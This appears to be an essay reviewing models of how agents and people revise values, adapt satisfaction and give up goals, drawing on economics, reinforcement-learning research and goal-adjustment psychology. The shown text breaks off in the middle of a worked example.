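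A colleague might say that the manager is rationalizing, because she cut labour, got worse results than she had hoped for, and now talks about the satisfaction of a busy production line. March was more sympathetic to this than most theorists of choice, and described a "posterior rationality" in which people act first and discover their intentions by interpreting what they did. The manager's story about satisfaction may have nothing to do with why she values labour more. The change in what she values can still carry information about an error she cannot describe, and can raise output for that reason. But the manager who started at 200 hours would tell the same story just as sincerely, so such a story can't show whether the change has helped.

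### Trying other hours or building a better model

A manager who wants only output could escape in other ways. For example, starting from 40 hours, she could add an hour at a time for as long as output rises, which would take her to 50. But she would have to trust her records over her model, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent does when it scores options by their past results. If she tries 60 hours once and then returns to her usual calculations, her estimate rises briefly and she drifts back to 40.

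Changing what is valued works better than this half-hearted exploration. Suppose the manager at 40 hours tries 60 for one round. She expects 1,200 units and gets 1,600, the same as usual, so she loses no output by trying. The surprise raises w. When she cuts back, her disappointment raises it again, and she settles at 42.5 hours and 1,644 units. Her model cannot record what she learned at 60 hours, but w keeps part of it. This seems to me the most attractive feature of the idea, though the example also shows that changing what is valued doesn't replace exploration.

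A better model would solve the problem outright. If she starts at 60 hours, she gets 1,600 units in the first round and 1,656 from 43.3 hours in the second. A model that added an unknown fixed gain or loss, c, would fit both results only if b is 100 and c is −800, so she could move to 50 hours in the third round. Her estimate of labour's productivity changes whenever she changes her hours, which already hints that her current model is missing something.

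In a later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel replaced the weighted sum of features with a signature table, which he thought much superior. The program improved greatly, although it still couldn't outplay masters. Changing how the program represented the game evidently offered gains that adjusting the old weights did not.

Cohen and Axelrod would reply to both proposals by appealing to complexity. In a simplified factory with one omitted number, it is obvious which number to add. A real manager may have left out hundreds of things, and she can't test or even list them all. Changing what she values gives her another way to adjust her decisions while her beliefs stay wrong. This is a fair defence of having some such mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mechanism has to change her final goals. Adjusting a rule of thumb by the same formula would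 cope with the same complexity.

### When the factory keeps changing

The gains so far depend on the factory staying the same. Suppose instead that the manager has settled at 40 hours and b rises permanently from 100 to 110. Output jumps by 400 units, but since she hasn't changed her hours, w stays at 0. She then adds labour, is pleased with the result, and w rises by about 0.3 before she settles again. If b had fallen to 90, she would have cut labour, been disappointed, and w would have risen by about 0.4. Either way, the shock prompts her to try different hours, and she ends up closer to the best number.

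But if she settles after each shock, nothing ever lowers w. The drag stops w from running away after a single shock, but w still rises a little with each one. After enough shocks it will pass its ideal value and keep rising, and eventually she will use far too much labour.

Short-lived changes cause the opposite problem. Suppose b alternates between 105 and 95. After a good round, the manager overestimates labour and uses more of it, and the bad round that follows disappoints her. She then uses less, and the next good round pleases her. Both experiences make her value labour less, although her hours did not cause the changes in b. If she starts at 40 hours with w at 0, after ten rounds w has fallen to −7 and she is using between 33 and 38 hours. With fixed goals she would have used between 38 and 42, and the best fixed choice is still 50.

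She could protect herself by averaging over many rounds before letting her values change, but she would then respond more slowly to lasting changes. To get the balance right, she would need to know roughly how quickly her world changes and what the changes look like. Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent depended on similar information, but a manager who has not noticed a thief taking a third of her output may not have it.

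The environment can also change because people's values do. Day shows this with two groups of consumers who trade two goods through a dealer. The dealer raises the price of a good when people want more than is available and lowers it when they want less. If tastes are fixed and the dealer adjusts the price gently enough, the price settles. If the price is fixed and consumers' tastes change with what they consume, their tastes settle too. When both change at once, the price may cycle or move erratically without ever repeating.

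Whether the price settles depends on how strongly the dealer reacts, measured by λX²/Y, where λ is the speed of adjustment and X and Y are the supplies of the two goods. Suppose the group that supplies the first good spends half its income on that good, and the other group spends four-fifths of its income on it. The price then settles as long as λX²/Y is below 6.4. But if experience gradually leads the suppliers to spend nothing on the good and the other group to spend everything on it, the limit falls to 2. A market in which λX²/Y is 3 would be stable at first but become unstable as the consumers' tastes settled.

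## Why satisfaction adjusts to circumstances

The factory manager's surprises changed what she valued. Surprise also affects how much people enjoy getting what they wanted all along. A runner who finishes a marathon in under four hours for the first time may be delighted for weeks. By the fifth time, the same result may hardly please her, though she would still prefer it to a slower one.

Psychologists call this adjustment hedonic adaptation. *Hedonic Capital*, a working paper on well-being, describes it as the way people recover from bad events and get used to good ones. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) summarises a well-known example, a 1978 study in which Philip Brickman and colleagues found that lottery winners were in general no happier than other people and took less pleasure in everyday events.

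Several economists have argued that adaptation helps people choose, even though it takes away the pleasure they work for.

### A scale with too few steps

*Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) models an agent that can distinguish only a few levels of utility. Each option has a true value between 0 and 1, which measures how much it adds to the agent's biological fitness. The agent repeatedly chooses between two options drawn from the same distribution and picks the one with the higher utility. Its utility rises only in steps, at values called thresholds. The agent can choose the worse option only when both values lie between the same two thresholds, because the options then feel equally good and it picks one at random.

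The simplest such agent has one threshold, so every option feels either good or bad. Suppose all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely and the threshold is at 0.5. Half the time, the two options fall on opposite sides of the threshold and the agent chooses correctly. The rest of the time it guesses, so it picks the worse option in 25 per cent of all choices. With the threshold at 0.8, it would pick the worse option in 34 per cent of choices.

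Now suppose the agent's world improves, so that the chance that an option is worth less than x falls from x to x⁵. Only one option in 32 is now worth less than 0.5. If the threshold stays at 0.5, both options feel good 94 per cent of the time, and the agent errs in 47 per cent of its choices, hardly better than choosing at random. If the threshold rises to the new median, 0.87, the error rate returns to 25 per cent.

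| Options | Threshold at 0.5 | Threshold at 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.8 | Picks 0.8 | Guesses |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | Guesses | Picks 0.9 |
| 0.8 and 0.95 | Guesses | Picks 0.95 |
| 0.9 and 0.95 | Guesses | Guesses |

Once the agent moves its threshold, it can no longer tell an option worth 0.3 from one worth 0.8. It rarely needs to, because only 6 per cent of its choices now include an option worth less than 0.5.

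### A rule that moves the steps

The agent can find the right place for its thresholds without knowing the distribution of results. In Robson and colleagues' model, whenever a result arrives, the nearest threshold on each side moves a small fixed distance towards it. An agent with one threshold moves it up after a good result and down after a bad one. Just after the world improves, 31 results in 32 push the threshold up. If it moves by 0.001 each time, it rises by about 0.09 over the first hundred results. It then slows down as more results fall below it, and eventually hovers around the median result.

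Robson and colleagues proved that, as the distance per move shrinks, the thresholds settle where they divide the results into equally likely groups, however many thresholds there are. Three thresholds, for example, settle at the quartiles. This arrangement produces the fewest errors. With very many thresholds, the utility of a result becomes the share of results that fall below it. A marathon time that beats 70 per cent of the runner's current times would have a utility of 0.7, however fast or slow she is.

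Hedonic adaptation follows. In the one-threshold example, suppose a good result counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. Average utility is 0.5 before the improvement, jumps to 0.97 just after it, and falls back to 0.5 as the threshold rises, even though the average option is now worth 0.83 instead of 0.5. A result of 0.6 that felt good before the improvement feels bad once the threshold has risen.

Moving the thresholds in larger steps lets the agent adapt faster, but they keep jumping about instead of settling in precise positions. Robson and colleagues suggest that adaptation should be fast where circumstances change often, as in a game of poker for pennies, and slow where they seldom change, as when someone moves to a new part of the country. As with Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent, the rate of adaptation therefore has to be roughly right, whether a designer or evolution sets it.

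Because the thresholds lag behind the results, a rising series feels better than a falling one. Suppose results improve each time by a fifth of the distance the threshold moves. The threshold then settles where 60 per cent of results are above it and feel good. If results worsen at the same rate, only 40 per cent feel good. An agent can therefore be more satisfied while climbing out of poverty than during a slow decline from great wealth, even if it is richer throughout the decline. Gershman cites experiments in which people preferred rising payments to falling ones even when the rising payments added up to less.

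Some errors lose more fitness than others, so a single threshold yields the most fitness at the mean, not at the median, where errors are fewest. In the improved world, an agent that always chose correctly would get 0.909 on average, and one that chose by coin toss would get 0.833. An agent with its threshold still at 0.5 gets 0.846, one at the median gets 0.887 and one at the mean gets 0.889. An agent that notices only which side of the threshold a result falls on can't find the mean exactly. Robson and colleagues give a modified rule that makes thresholds more likely to move when the gap between them is wide. With many thresholds, this rule comes close to the best arrangement, but the example suggests that the simple rule already provides most of the benefit.

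The argument depends on the agent having few levels of utility. After the same improvement, an agent with nine thresholds stuck at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 would err in about 14 per cent of its choices, compared with 5 per cent once its thresholds had moved. But even with stuck thresholds, it would err only when the options were less than 0.1 apart. An agent with hundreds of levels would gain very little from adapting.

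Adaptation also makes satisfaction a poor measure of how well things are going. Robson and colleagues point out that if everyone's income doubled, average utility would rise and then fall back to where it was. The psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in Michigan and Los Angeles were about equally satisfied with their lives, but that the Michigan students expected the Californians to be much happier. They concluded that the utility people use when deciding whether to move is defective. Robson and colleagues disagree. On their account, people acquire a utility scale that suits the place where they live, so neither the Michigan scale nor the Californian one is defective. That seems right if the scale is meant to rank options, but a student who moves to California to feel happier will still have made a mistake.

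### Happiness as a signal

Rayo and Becker (2007) reached a similar conclusion earlier, in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, by assuming a different limit on perception. They compare happiness to a measuring instrument, such as an eye whose pupil opens in the dark. In their model, a forager chooses an action, her action and chance determine how much fruit she collects, and that amount determines her happiness. Her happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and she can't rank two actions if the difference in their expected happiness is too small. Rayo and Becker treat evolution as a designer choosing the happiness function that leads her to collect the most fruit.

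Suppose one direction yields 10 kilos of fruit on average and another 9, with a standard deviation of 2 kilos in each. If her happiness rises evenly from 0 with no fruit to 1 with 20 kilos, she can expect 0.05 more happiness from the better direction. If it jumps from 0 to 1 at 9.5 kilos, she will be happy about 60 per cent of the time in the better direction and 40 per cent in the worse one, so her expected happiness differs by 0.2. If she can't feel differences smaller than 0.1, she can tell which direction is better only with the second function. Rayo and Becker proved that a single jump is the best possible function in their model.

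The jump also has to move when her opportunities change. If the two directions start yielding 20 and 19 kilos, she will nearly always collect more than 9.5, so a jump at 9.5 no longer helps her choose. If her happiness had no limits, neither the jump nor its movement would be necessary, because a steep enough function could make any difference large enough to feel.

The best place for the jump depends on what she can expect to achieve, so it should move when she learns more about that. She learns from her own past results, which leads to habituation, and from her neighbours' results, which leads to envy. If her neighbours bring home more fruit today, more was probably available, so her own haul disappoints her. If they bring home more every day, the effect fades as she gets used to their success as well as her own.

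Rayo and Becker's forager needs only one step, whereas Robson and colleagues' agent always does better with more steps. Robson and colleagues' rule explains how a brain could move a step quickly, which Rayo and Becker leave out. Both models describe what evolution would favour if perception were this limited, but neither shows that perception is this limited.

### Rewards that help an agent learn

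Adaptation might also help an agent learn, even if the agent can perceive differences perfectly well. This idea comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Singh, Lewis and colleagues developed the framework in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) and *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). They separated the reward an agent learns from and the measure by which a designer or evolution judges the agent, then searched for the reward that led to the highest score on that measure.

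An agent with limited abilities may do best when its reward differs from the measure of its success. A monkey's evolutionary success is measured by its descendants, but it doesn't need to want descendants to succeed. Monkeys will work on mechanical puzzles for hours without any external reward, and Singh and colleagues think it likely that evolution made exploration and play enjoyable because they contributed to reproductive success.

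In 2022 Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness*, used this framework to test whether adaptation and comparison make good rewards. Their agents learned from a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Here r is the objective reward, such as 1 for reaching food. Q is the agent's current estimate of the long-run value of the action it just took, so the second term shrinks as the agent comes to expect what it gets. ρ is an aspiration level the designer supplies. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, together with many aspiration levels, and scored every agent by the total objective reward it collected.

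Most of the agents lived in a grid of 49 squares with walls, one food square, and some squares that poisoned or trapped them. In the first world, the food stayed in one place and the agent could stay with it. In the second world, the agent jumped to a random square each time it reached the food. In the third world, the food moved every 1,250 steps. The fourth world was like the second but had 169 squares, so food was harder to find. The table gives average scores over 100 versions of each world.

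| World | Objective reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent jumps after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Larger grid | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

Comparison helps because it makes familiar, empty squares unattractive. The agents start with an estimate of 0 for every square. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an empty square gives a reward of −0.95, so the agent soon prefers squares it hasn't visited. An agent that learns only from objective reward gets 0 from an empty square and has no reason to prefer a new one, so it wanders until it happens to find the food.

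High estimates make agents slow to leave a square after its food has moved. These agents value a reward one step later at 99 per cent of the same reward now, so a square that gives 1 at every step is worth 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. Once the food has gone, an agent that learns only from objective reward stays there for a long time while its estimate slowly falls. The comparing agent gets only 0.05 per step from the food, so its estimate is 5 and it leaves much sooner. With expectation added, the estimate is about 1.04, so an agent that has adapted to the food isn't strongly drawn to the square once the food has gone.

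None of this requires the comparing agent to have new preferences. Subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the best long-run course of action unchanged, just as adding 30 to every utility left the injured runner's preferences unchanged. But the expectation term makes the agent more short-sighted. Working through the learning rule shows that a weight of 0.1 on this term makes the agent value a reward one step later at about 90 per cent of its immediate value, instead of 99. That may not be a drawback in a world where food soon moves.

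### The price of never being satisfied

If we take the reward that the comparing agents learn from as a rough stand-in for happiness, as Dubey and colleagues do, the agents that collected the most food were usually somewhat unhappy. Agents with very low aspirations were happy but did badly. With an aspiration level of −0.1, for example, an agent gets a reward of 0.1 from every empty square, so it can be content without ever finding the food.

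Aspirations that are too high also do harm. In the larger grid, the comparing agent sometimes learned to avoid the food, because reaching it sent the agent back to squares it had visited many times, whose values had fallen slightly with each visit. Adding the expectation term stopped this decline, because a reward of 0 is better than expected when the agent already expects a square to be bad. In a simplified version of this world, lowering the aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through the agent's life also solved the problem.

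Dubey and colleagues ran further tests with ten slot machines over 5,000 rounds. When the payoffs drifted constantly, the best agent started with an aspiration level of 1.5 and raised it by 0.005 every round. It collected 34,609 on average, compared with 32,220 for an agent without aspirations and 30,880 for one whose aspirations stayed fixed. But by the last round its aspiration level had passed 26, while its average payoff over all rounds was about 7, so it became less satisfied even as it earned more. When all ten machines paid nearly the same, the agents that compared their payoffs with an aspiration level were dissatisfied throughout and gained nothing from it.

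Some of the gains come from using a weak learner as the baseline. When the payoffs stayed the same, the best comparing agent collected 4,796 and the agent without aspirations collected 4,384. A standard algorithm that gives a bonus to machines it has tried less often collected 4,876 without any aspiration level. Comparing agents did better after a sudden change than that algorithm, which isn't designed for changing payoffs. Dubey and colleagues also appear to have chosen the agents' settings using the same worlds they scored them on, which favours agents with more settings to adjust. The differences in the first three worlds are probably too large for that to explain. Still, the simulations show only that dissatisfaction can make up for poor exploration, and they don't show that a capable learner needs it.

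In all these models, the agent's inner scale changes while an outer measure of success stays fixed. That measure is fitness for Robson and colleagues' agent, fruit for Rayo and Becker's forager, and food or payoffs for Dubey and colleagues' agents. Because the measure is fixed, we can tell that adaptation helps, but we can learn little from the models about whether an agent should revise its final goals. Moving a threshold can create or break a tie between options, but it never makes the agent prefer 0.6 to 0.9. This is different from the fox deciding that it never wanted the grapes.

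### Satisfaction as surprise

*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Daswani and Leike (2015), defines happiness as surprise. An agent's happiness at each step is the amount by which its reward plus its new estimate of future reward exceeds what it expected. An airline passenger who gets a free drink just before hearing that the engines have failed is unhappy, because the bad news outweighs the drink.

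On this definition, an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, however rich that world is. It may still be lucky or unlucky, but luck averages out. Lottery winners return to their normal level of happiness once they have learned what to expect. The definition doesn't explain why some people are normally happier than others.

The evidence from people is mixed. Daswani and Leike tested their definition on data from a smartphone gambling game. Its predictions correlated with players' reported happiness at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.59 for a model based on rewards alone. The expected reward in that game was close to zero, so rewards and surprises were nearly the same and the test couldn't separate them. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, designed a task that could. Their 75 subjects chose repeatedly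 between two cars, and the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. The subjects' momentary happiness depended on learning and not on reward.

If happiness is pleasant surprise, an agent can easily get it by keeping its expectations low. Daswani and Leike note that an agent that always expected less than the worst possible future would be happy at every step. Such an agent would also have no reason to act sensibly.

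### Choosing goals for the surprise they promise

Gershman's *Subjective functions*, which first appeared in December 2025, goes further than the other models by letting the agent choose its own goals. A goal is a state that the agent tries to reach, such as the end of a maze, and it gets a reward of 1 for being there. To choose among goals, it uses what Gershman calls a subjective function, a higher-order objective that depends on the agent's own state. The one he proposes is expected prediction error:

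U = V − V̂

V is how much reward the agent will actually get by pursuing the goal, with later rewards counting for less, and V̂ is the agent's current estimate of V. Cohen and Axelrod's manager changed her values after a surprise, whereas this agent chooses goals because it expects them to bring pleasant surprises.

| Goal | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maze it has mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
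| A new maze it could learn | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A maze with no way out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A maze harder than it looks | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The agent picks the new maze. Once it has learned the way, V̂ matches V, the surprise disappears, and it moves on. An agent that maximised V would keep running the mastered maze for ever. Gershman connects this to an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds fetched a pencil from a wall. When an adult asked them to get one, most took a pencil within easy reach. When the adult suggested making a game of it, they tended to jump for a higher one, setting themselves a harder goal and then pursuing it quite efficiently.

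If the agent could accurately predict that a maze would go better than it expects, it could raise its estimate straight away, and no surprise would be left. Gershman avoids this problem with the formula by assuming that V̂ stays frozen, or changes slowly, while the agent works out U. How the agent could recognise promising goals in practice remains open, and Gershman says the framework is not yet a fully worked-out algorithm.

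An agent that chooses its own goals might also choose to find everything wonderful. Gershman therefore wants a subjective function that is hard to game by self-deception. If the agent made every state rewarding, its expectations would soon catch up and U would fall to 0. It could keep the surprises coming by learning more slowly, but it would then get less of what it was pursuing. To make this loss count once the agent has little left to learn, Gershman proposes mixing the two quantities:

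score = αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

With α at 0.3, the mastered maze scores 0.27 and the new one 0.46. If the agent could convince itself that the mastered maze was worth only 0.5, that maze would score 0.55, and the agent would go back to it because each visit would turn out better than expected. Low expectations bring a benefit unless α is 1. Gershman suggests in a footnote that people may differ in α, and that this may determine how prone they are to self-deception.

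The formula also predicts that an agent whose estimate is too high has a reason to avoid learning the truth, which can only disappoint it. Gershman cites a study of people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tended both to underestimate their risk and to avoid genetic testing.

In Dubey and colleagues' simulations, agents couldn't deceive themselves for long, because a designer counted the food they collected and discarded the settings that did badly. Gershman's agent has no such designer, but he presumes that natural selection removes the worst cases, since a creature that enjoys falling off cliffs will die early. Selection protects a population over many generations, but a person who has convinced herself to expect very little may live a long life without anything to correct her.

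## How people give up goals and take up new ones

Hedonic adaptation changes how pleased people are with a result, but they can still want the same thing. People also stop wanting things. After a year of failed comebacks, the injured runner might no longer mind missing the marathon and might care about coaching instead. Psychologists have mostly studied such changes by asking people how they respond when they can no longer achieve an important goal, and comparing the answers with how well those people are doing.

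### Changing the world or changing oneself

In 1982 the psychologists Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder distinguished primary control, in which people change their environment to fit their wishes, from secondary control, in which they change themselves to fit their environment. Heckhausen and Schulz later built a theory of human development on this distinction. *Individual differences in goal adjustment* (Kappes and Greve, 2024) compares this theory with two other models.

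According to Heckhausen and Schulz, people try to keep as much primary control as they can throughout life. When ordinary effort fails, they look for help, tools or unusual routes, so the runner might hire a physiotherapist. If that fails too, they use secondary control to limit the damage. She might decide that marathons matter less than she thought, compare herself with people who can't walk, or put the injury down to bad luck. The theory counts these adjustments as functional only if they help her keep or regain influence over her surroundings. It would be functional for her to give up the marathon to coach others, but not to give up all ambition.

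Brandtstädter's dual-process model describes two ways a person can close the gap between how things are and how she wants them to be. In the assimilative mode, or tenacious goal pursuit, she tries to change her situation to meet her goal. In the accommodative mode, or flexible goal adjustment, she adapts her goals to the situation. She may lower her standard, devalue the goal, find something good in the loss or turn to other goals. In this model, both modes serve to keep her sense of herself stable, consistent and positive.

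Wrosch and colleagues' model deals only with turning away from goals that are out of reach. It divides this into goal disengagement, which is giving up both effort and commitment, and goal reengagement, which is finding another goal, committing to it and starting work on it. The two are partly independent, since someone can drop a goal long before finding another, or take up a new one while still committed to the old one. Disengagement spares people repeated failure and frees their time, and reengagement gives them a purpose.

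None of these models distinguishes intermediate goals from final goals. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes of goal adjustment* (Riddell and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to reengage: finding another means to the same higher goal, forming a new higher goal, or settling for a reduced version of the old one. If the runner's final goal was to compete, she could race as a swimmer, come to care about coaching instead, or enter a ten-kilometre run. Only the change to coaching replaces her final goal, but all three may count as "new goals" on a questionnaire.

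### What makes people stop

In 1975 the psychologist Eric Klinger described a four-phase cycle of giving up a goal, which Kappes and Schattke (2022) summarise in *You have to let go sometimes*. When a goal becomes harder to reach, people often put in more effort and want it more at first. If this doesn't work, they become angry and frustrated, then sad and resigned. Finally they recover and commit to something new.

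Motivation intensity theory predicts that effort rises with difficulty as long as success seems possible and worth the effort, and then drops steeply. Someone may therefore be working harder than ever just before giving up. Suppose that finishing a marathon is worth at most ten hours of training a week to a runner. She will train for six hours if that is enough and nine if she needs to, but she will stop if she needs eleven.

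Many people go through a period of conflict before they give up a goal, which the psychologist Veronika Brandstätter and colleagues call an action crisis. Before people commit to a goal, they weigh how desirable and attainable it is. Once committed, they concentrate on how to reach it and tend to screen out doubts. After repeated setbacks, they may start weighing the goal again while still pursuing it. The runner in an action crisis keeps training but repeatedly wonders whether to continue, without either revising her plan or recommitting to it.

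An action crisis is uncomfortable and often associated with poorer wellbeing and health. Over time, people in one tend to see the goal as less attainable and less desirable, and improved wellbeing is associated mainly with the fall in desirability. But not everyone in a crisis gives up. Kappes and Schattke suggest that occasional good experiences with the goal may prolong the crisis, so one pleasant run a month could keep the runner undecided for a year.

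People doubt a goal more when their progress is slow compared with their own usual rate or with other people's. If they blame the slow progress on an obstacle they think they can overcome, they tend to get angry, which supports further effort, but if they think they can't overcome it, they tend to become sad and lose interest.

Across the studies that Riddell and colleagues reviewed, disengagement correlated with being in an action crisis (r = .36, seven estimates), seeing the situation as a threat (r = .42, three estimates) and getting negative feedback about whether the goal was suitable (r = .45, three estimates). The correlation was only .14 for the whole category of things that make a goal less attractive or attainable, and .16 in longitudinal and experimental studies alone.

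The review did not find reliable evidence that low mood leads people to disengage, although several theories give sadness that role. Mood was more clearly linked to reengagement, which correlated at .41 with optimism and .37 with positive mood. The factors that lead people to drop a goal may therefore be quite different from those that help them find another. Riddell and colleagues suggest that a single trigger is usually not enough, and that people change course when several together reach a tipping point.

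A good alternative also makes stopping easier. In a 1999 experiment by Aspinwall and Richter, people worked on anagrams that had no solution. Most kept trying until time ran out when they had nothing else to do, but when they could switch to other tasks, the optimists left the anagrams much sooner than the others did.

### Stopping without letting go

A person can stop acting on a goal and still want it. Kappes and Schattke describe a study in which Hubley and Scholer asked people during the COVID-19 pandemic about "frozen" goals, which were goals they still cared about but were no longer pursuing. People with a larger share of frozen goals reported more stress, anxiety and depression. The frozen goals may have caused some of this distress, but losing a job or falling ill would probably have led to more of both.

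Psychologists disagree about whether people can give up a goal deliberately. Heckhausen and colleagues think they can. Brandtstädter and Rothermund argue that people can't stop valuing something by deciding to, and that a decision to drop a goal already involves a change in preferences. On their view, people can at most arrange conditions that make giving up the goal more likely.

Two experiments suggest that people can begin to give up a goal without deciding to. Rühs and colleagues gave people a social goal and then prevented them from pursuing it. Their mood worsened and they came to find the goal less desirable. Those whose desire for the goal fell further were more likely to recover from their bad mood later, though their positive mood didn't increase.

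Mayer and Freund gave people two goals that competed for their time and made them stop working on one, either permanently or temporarily. Both groups came to value that goal less, but the drop was larger when the interruption was permanent. When people in the temporary group could choose whether to resume the goal, those who did had devalued it only a little, while those who didn't had already devalued it about as much as the permanent group.

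This limits how far the argument for keeping final goals fixed applies to people. Nobody offered these participants a new goal to accept or refuse. The experimenters blocked their actions, and their valuations began to change. A person who wanted to protect her goals would have to notice this process and resist it. (Both experiments used goals set up by the experimenters, so final goals that people have held for years may be harder to shift.)

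Why people give up a goal may affect how completely they let go of it. In two studies by Holding and colleagues, people who gave up a goal because it no longer reflected their values reported more progress in letting go than people who stopped out of shame or pressure. The second group was more likely to question the decision to stop, which the researchers call an "inaction crisis".

### Students, older adults and parents

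Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues (2003), in *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals*, tested whether people who generally find it easy to give up goals and take up new ones are better off. Their ten-item questionnaire begins "If I have to stop pursuing an important goal in my life". Four items measure disengagement, such as how easy it is to stop thinking about the goal, and six measure reengagement, such as whether the person starts working on other goals.

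The first study surveyed 115 American undergraduates, using a longer version of the disengagement questions. After allowing for sex and race, the two tendencies together explained between 11 and 23 per cent of the differences in each outcome, with the lowest figure for stress and the highest for sense of purpose. Each standardised coefficient below is the number of standard deviations by which an outcome changes when one tendency is one standard deviation higher and the other stays the same.

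| Result | Disengagement | Reengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived stress | −.19 | −.30 |
| Intrusive thoughts about problems | −.26 | −.38 |
| Sense of control over one's life | .19 | .40 |
| Purpose in life | .02 (not significant) | .49 |

Reengagement had the stronger link with all four. It mattered most for students who found it hard to let go. Its coefficient for stress was −.61 among these students, compared with −.10 among those who let go easily. Having a new goal seemed to protect students who couldn't drop the old one.

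The second study measured how far positive feelings outweighed negative ones over the past year in 62 young adults and 58 adults aged 55 to 89 in Montreal. Neither letting go easily nor readily taking up new goals was related to this balance across the whole sample, but the two combined differently in each age group. Young adults who found it hard to let go felt better if they readily took up new goals, much like the students in the first study. Older adults felt particularly bad if they let go easily but had trouble finding something new. Wrosch and colleagues conclude that an older person with few alternatives may be better off staying committed to an unattainable goal than having nothing to pursue.

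The third study compared 20 parents whose child was being treated for cancer with 25 parents of healthy children. On a depression scale from 0 to 60, the parents of sick children averaged 18.65 and the other parents 7.24. Among the parents of sick children, disengagement and reengagement were both associated with less depression, with coefficients of −.46 and −.54. The coefficients for the other parents were −.07 and −.10.

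With only 20 parents in the cancer group, these figures are very uncertain. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for reengagement but not quite for disengagement (p = .08). The parents of sick children did not find it easier than the others to give up goals or take up new ones, so a crisis apparently doesn't make people better at either, even though both abilities would help them cope.

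All three studies questioned people only once. Wrosch and colleagues point out that the causation could be reversed, since people who already feel well may find it easier to give up goals and take up new ones.

### What 235 studies found

Riddell and colleagues combined 1,421 effect sizes from 235 studies. They separated disengagement and reengagement from flexibility, a general willingness to adjust one's goals, and wellbeing, such as satisfaction with life, from "illbeing", such as depression, stress and anxiety. "Functioning" and "impairment" refer to physical health and social life. The table gives their estimated correlations, with "unclear" where the data are compatible with no correlation.

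| Outcome | Disengagement | Reengagement | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −.025 (unclear) | .255 | .326 |
| Illbeing | −.118 | −.206 | −.266 |
| Functioning | −.055 (unclear) | .097 (unclear) | .188 |
| Impairment | .156 | −.149 (unclear) | −.144 (unclear) |
| Goal progress | −.128 | .100 (unclear) | .156 |

People who give up goals easily are slightly less distressed but no happier, while those who take up new goals are both less distressed and happier. This fits Wrosch's idea that letting go brings relief and new goals bring purpose. But the link between giving up goals easily and lower distress is weak. The correlation is −.118, which accounts for only about 1.4 per cent of the differences in distress between people. Flexibility accounts for nearly 11 per cent of the differences in wellbeing.

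Riddell and colleagues also cite two separate, earlier meta-analyses. The first covered 7,241 people and found correlations with wellbeing of .08 for disengagement and .19 for reengagement. The second covered 28,145 people and found a correlation of .32 for accommodative coping. The first also linked disengagement with less distress but not with more positive feelings, a difference that an overall figure for wellbeing doesn't show. Its .08 for disengagement is therefore not necessarily inconsistent with the newer −.025.

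The negative correlation between disengagement and goal progress is unsurprising, because people who stop pursuing a goal will make less progress on it. It would be more useful to know whether they then make more progress towards what they ultimately want. Riddell and colleagues cite experiments in which people often got further with a broader aim after dropping a lower-level goal they couldn't reach. These experiments support revising intermediate goals but not final ones.

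About 36 per cent of the studies followed people over time or ran experiments. The main results largely held when the researchers analysed these studies alone. Disengagement went with less illbeing (−.12) and less goal progress (−.12), and reengagement with more wellbeing (.29). Flexibility went with more wellbeing (.28) and more progress (.26). But the link between disengagement and impairment disappeared. That link may have arisen because illness forces people to give up goals.

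Following people over time does not rule out other causes, such as money or an optimistic temperament. The results also varied widely between studies, so the averages may not describe any particular group well. For most of the clearer links, the researchers found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published. They did not correct for it because experts disagree about how. They rated the overall evidence as low to moderate quality, although most individual studies scored well.

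### What the questionnaires measure

Most results on disengagement and reengagement come from the questionnaire by Wrosch and colleagues, and most on flexibility come from Brandtstädter's. Kappes and Greve gave both to 433 people online and found almost no correlation (.02) between flexibility and disengagement. Brandtstädter's flexibility scale has no items about letting go itself. On one item, people report whether they usually find something positive even when they give up something they cherish.

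A person who agrees with that item will probably also say she is satisfied with her life, whether or not she has ever changed a goal. In the survey, flexibility correlated at .68 with both self-esteem and a habit of seeing the good side of bad events. The strong link between flexibility and wellbeing may therefore reflect a cheerful outlook as much as any benefit from revising goals.

Disengagement was linked to worse outcomes in this survey than in Wrosch's studies. People who said they let go easily had less confidence in their abilities (−.35), lower self-esteem (−.18) and less positive feeling (−.32), and their negative feelings were no weaker. Kappes and Greve suspect that the scale partly measures a tendency to give up too readily. Someone who abandons everything at the first difficulty and someone who persists for years and then lets go gracefully could both truthfully answer that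 they find it easy to reduce their effort.

### Why feeling better does not show a good choice

Suppose 200 runners have the same injury and each has a 60 per cent chance of recovering in time for a race. Half give up at once, get used to the idea and later rate their lives at 7 out of 10. The other half keep trying. Sixty of them race and rate their lives at 9, while the forty who miss the race rate theirs at 4.

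average rating of those who kept trying = 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7

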